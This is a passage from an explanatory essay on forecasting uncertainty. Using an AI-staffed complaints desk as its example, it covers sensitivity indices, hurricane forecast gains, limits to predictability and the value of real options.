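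Steering has the opposite effect. Suppose the manager changes the agents' instructions every week to remove a tenth of any gap between recorded complaints and a target of 200. Errors in the growth rule and chance shocks now fade, with $a = 0.9$. But if the 10% measurement error is a lasting bias, none of it fades, because the manager steers by the biased count. At 52 weeks the standard deviation is 0.18, with 30% of the variance due to measurement, 30% to the growth rule and 40% to chance. The figures at ten years are almost identical, with a range of 140 to 286 complaints.

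A phone survey is therefore well worth paying for if the manager adjusts the desk's instructions during the year, though it would be nearly worthless to a manager who only watches. The ten-year range is far too narrow to believe, because it assumes that changing the instructions will keep having the same effect for ten years. Still, a weekly correction of this kind would narrow the range more than any of the improvements in knowledge considered so far.

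### Sources that interact

Adding up each unknown's separate share of the uncertainty fails when the effect of one unknown depends on another. Suppose a refund trick has an even chance of spreading, and 400 customers a week try it if it does. Independently, there is an even chance that the trick works on the agents. The firm then pays 400 false refunds a week if both happen and none otherwise. The average is 100 and the variance is 30,000.

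If the manager learns whether the trick will spread, the expected number of false refunds becomes either 0 or 200. The variance of those two values is 10,000, a third of the total. Whether the agents will fall for the trick accounts for another third. The last third comes from how the two unknowns combine, and the manager can remove it only by learning both.

Variance-based sensitivity analysis does this for any number of unknowns. For an output $Y$ and inputs $X_1, X_2, \dots$, it calculates two figures for each input:

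$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_i^{\text{tot}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $X_{\sim i}$ means every input except $X_i$. The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of variance that the forecaster would expect to remove by learning $X_i$ alone. The total index is the share that would remain after learning everything else. In the refund example these are 1/3 and 2/3 for each unknown. The gap between them measures interaction, as *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) explains, and if the two indices are close, the forecaster can read the shares almost directly from the first.

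*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) applies the method to a model of how metals behave under strain. One of the model's ten inputs explains about 70% of the variance by itself. The next two explain about 10% and 5%, and their interactions with the first add 6% and 3%. A researcher with a limited budget would therefore know to start by reducing uncertainty about the first input.

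The calculation can need a very large number of runs, which is a problem if each run simulates ten agents and their customers for a year. Francom and Nachtsheim reduce the number with an emulator, a fast statistical imitation of the slow model. Their emulator, fitted to 1,000 runs, gave the same indices as two million runs of the model. *SSRCA* (2025) applies total indices to agent-based models, which resemble the desk more closely because they simulate many interacting individuals. In such a simulator, repeated runs with the same inputs differ by chance, so the manager also has to measure that variation to avoid attributing it to the inputs.

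The standard indices also require inputs that vary independently. If, for example, firms with careless agents tend to attract customers who share tricks, the simple split no longer holds. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend Shapley values for such cases. These come from game theory and divide each interaction fairly among the inputs involved, so the shares still add up to the total. In the refund example, each unknown would get half.

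Neither index measures what the manager could achieve by changing the system. If the firm adds a check that defeats the trick, the number of false refunds will certainly fall to zero, and nobody needs to find out whether the trick would have spread.

### An extra day of warning for hurricanes

Hurricane forecasting shows how much predictions can improve when the rules get better but the instruments stay the same. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), published in August alongside a paper in *Nature*, reports a model whose three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At the pace of the last 20 years, that improvement would have taken about a decade. The model was tested on the paths, strength and wind extent of storms from 2023 and 2024.

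The researchers trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and on records of almost 5,000 past storms. The model starts from the state of the atmosphere on a grid with squares 28 kilometres wide, which is about 100 times coarser than the data that traditional models of storm strength need. The extra day must have come mostly from better rules, which the model learned from data, because it did not have a sharper view of the present storm.

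The result surprised forecasters, who had thought that predicting a storm's strength depended mainly on fine detail. Google DeepMind says that nobody yet fully understands why the coarse data are enough. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes an AI model that has a grid of about the same size but tends to underestimate the strongest winds. ECMWF attributes this error to both the coarse grid and its training method, and reduces it with a second model that has learned the first one's typical mistakes. Google DeepMind's success at about the same resolution suggests that the training contributed more to the error than the grid did.

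Computing power helped in a different way, by increasing the number of possible courses the system produced for each storm from 50 in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026. If a dangerous course has a 1% chance, a set of 50 independent scenarios misses it about 60% of the time, while a set of 1,000 almost never does. More scenarios give a better estimate of the odds, but they don't make the storm more predictable.

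### Which remedy reduces which error

The four sources of error respond to different remedies. The evidence in the table comes from different fields, so it shows what a remedy can do but not how much it would reduce error for a particular AI system.

| Remedy | What it can reduce | What it can't reduce | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Incomplete rules, by supplying a missing mechanism; combinatorial explosion, by supplying a shortcut | Errors already in the records; chance | In the cellular automaton Rule 90, one comparison replaces 524,800 |
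| Data | Incomplete rules, if the data come from the conditions of the forecast; apparent chance, if the data include a new and relevant fact | A change in the rules after the records end; the number of possible courses | Training on past weather and storms gave Google DeepMind an extra day |
| Instruments | Measurement error; apparent chance that comes from something nobody was recording | Wrong rules; the number of possible courses | Starting from ocean observations halved one model's error variance for the first decade, as Hawkins and Sutton report |
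| Computing power | Combinatorial explosion, by sampling more courses | Wrong rules; bad records; which course chance will take | With 1,000 scenarios per storm instead of 50, forecasters rarely miss a 1% outcome |

A remedy for uncertainty often works only in combination with another. For example, a new theory of how customers learn tricks is of little use until the firm records which phrases they type, and those records are hard to interpret without some theory. Better instruments add little to a forecast whose errors double quickly.

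### Whether anyone can know that a limit has been reached

After enough attempts to improve a forecast, someone will propose that the rest is luck. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, make the case with data from Twitter. They divide success into skill, meaning every stable quality of the thing in question, and luck, meaning everything else. If $S$ is success and $Q$ is skill, the share of variance due to luck is

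$$F = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(S \mid Q)]}{\operatorname{Var}(S)} = 1 - R^2,$$

where $R^2$ is the score of a perfect model that knows $Q$ exactly. In a world of pure skill $F$ is 0, and in a world of pure luck it is 1.

They then tried to predict how widely individual tweets would spread. Even with an exceptional amount of information about users, content and past performance, including how identical content had done before, their best model explained less than half of the variance. They concluded that predictions would be far from perfect even with unlimited data, and that the achievable accuracy is probably lower still in other social systems, where data are harder to get.

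Yan and Rahal hold that nobody can know how much of a prediction's error is due to chance. To measure that part, a researcher would first have to remove every other error, which requires a perfect record of all the relevant facts and the true relationship between them. Nobody can check that this has happened. New kinds of data may later explain what looked like chance, and Yan and Rahal point out that some biological data researchers now use were impractical to collect until recently.

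Some of Martin and colleagues' own evidence supports this reply. They simulated the spread of posts through a network and found that a forecaster with perfect knowledge could do much better than any real model. The forecaster's accuracy fell sharply when they added a small error to its estimate of each post's quality. Better measurement could in principle reduce that error, so their practical limit combines chance with ignorance. The limit may well be a good guide to what forecasters will achieve in the next few years, but that is a weaker claim.

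Another argument for irreducible luck, though not a strong one, is that a model can be right on average while missing individual cases. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter model whose average predictions matched average outcomes almost perfectly, although it explained only about a third of the variance between individual cases, and they take this as a sign that part of the error can't be removed. But in the marketing-calendar example, a manager who gave every week a 50% chance of a high count would also be right on average, even though the calendar allowed a much better forecast.

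Other researchers think that estimating a limit is both possible and useful. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing the estimated limit with the accuracy of the best existing method, and working further on the method only if the gap is large. Catt similarly separates horizons where a better model would help from horizons where almost no further improvement is possible with the available information. These proposals are compatible with Yan and Rahal's view, because they concern the limit for one stated set of information, and an estimate of that limit cannot show that there are no new facts to find.

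Theorists can prove that some systems have a limit to their predictability. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes theoretical physical systems whose future even an all-knowing observer could not determine. A proof of this kind needs a complete description of the system, which nobody has for a firm and its customers. Hawkins and Sutton wrote that limits may exist for climate models, but that there was "no evidence that these limits have yet been reached".

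The best evidence would come from running the same history more than once. Take many different starting states of a simulated desk, and from each one run the following year twice with fresh random draws. Two runs from the same start share everything about that start, including facts nobody has recorded, and differ only by luck. So if $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the two results, and $S_0$ is the starting state,

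$$\operatorname{Corr}(Y_1, Y_2) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S_0]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

This is the highest $R^2$ that any forecast from the starting state could reach. If the correlation is 0.6, no one can predict more than 60% of the variance without knowing the random draws in advance, however good their theory or instruments. Yan and Rahal's objection doesn't apply here, because the experimenter can hold all the facts fixed without knowing which ones matter.

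Developers can repeat a run with AI agents, which are much easier to copy than people, but the result applies only to the simulated customers the agents deal with. Nobody can rerun a year in a real market. Posting identical content on different days comes fairly close to a repeated run, though the audience and the news will have changed.

Where no copies exist, Yan and Rahal suggest varying the information. Researchers can add or remove a group of variables, or replace a crude measure with a careful one, and see how quickly each kind of error falls. If adding ten quite different kinds of record doesn't improve a forecast, that is decent evidence that the remaining error will be hard to remove, and much stronger evidence than if adding ten times as many rows of the same record doesn't improve it.

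One better forecast can refute the claim that forecasts have reached their limit, but repeated failures to improve them can only make the claim more plausible. Decades of experience supported the belief that forecasters needed fine detail to predict a hurricane's strength. It is therefore more accurate for a manager to tell the firm's directors that nobody has found a way to reduce the leftover error at a price worth paying than to call it irreducible.

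### Acting on the error that remains

Some error will remain when the manager has to decide. The first step is to publish a range instead of a single number. Farmer and Lafond warn that single-number forecasts can be dangerous if people take them too seriously when the uncertainty is large. Using records of many technologies, they estimated about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. That is more useful to an investor than a predicted price. For the desk's first year, the equivalent is a range of 57 to 702 complaints a week, so the firm needs a plan for 700.

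At ten years the range is meaningless, and a few scenarios are more useful. Hawkins and Sutton's data come from the same models run under three emissions scenarios. The manager could describe one future in which successors to the present agents run the desk, another in which most customers send agents of their own, and a third in which the law requires firms to make a human available. The manager could then look for decisions that would work tolerably in all three, and identify any that would be ruinous in one. The manager's data can't support precise probabilities for these scenarios.

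Setting dates for revising the forecast helps more than one might expect. Suppose the manager makes a new forecast after 26 weeks for the same final date. The records are now 51 weeks long and only 26 weeks remain, so the standard deviation falls from 0.64 to 0.33. The new range runs from about half to about twice the new central forecast, while the old range ran from less than a third to 3.5 times the old one. Martin and colleagues note that forecasts using early results are generally much more accurate than those using starting conditions alone, but that they give little guidance on how to make a product succeed in the first place. The manager should fix the dates in advance, since people tend to put off revising a forecast that is going badly. Setting a trigger for an early revision also helps. The model's 95% range for week 13 is 124 to 322 complaints, and a count outside it would be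 a reason to suspect the rule.

Revision is useful only if the firm can still change its decision. Suppose the agents will gain the firm \$400,000 a year if complaints settle at a low level and lose it \$500,000 a year if they settle at a high one. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the firm will learn which has occurred after the first year. Under a three-year contract with no exit, the firm expects to lose \$150,000. If it can leave after a year, it expects to lose \$50,000 in the first year and then has a 50% chance of gaining \$800,000 over the next two, for an expected gain of \$350,000. The right to leave is worth \$500,000, so the firm should accept a considerably higher price for a contract that includes it.

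Economists call such a right a real option. Its value depends on how uncertain the outcome is and how much the firm will learn before it has to choose, which is why analysts of real options also split variance. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of that work, the standard ways of estimating the indices can't handle inputs that depend on one another. At the desk, the cost of leaving probably rises with the number of complaints, because a firm with many angry customers will have to hire people in a hurry. The option would then be worth less than \$500,000, and it would be worth nothing if the firm could no longer leave because it had already dismissed its human staff.
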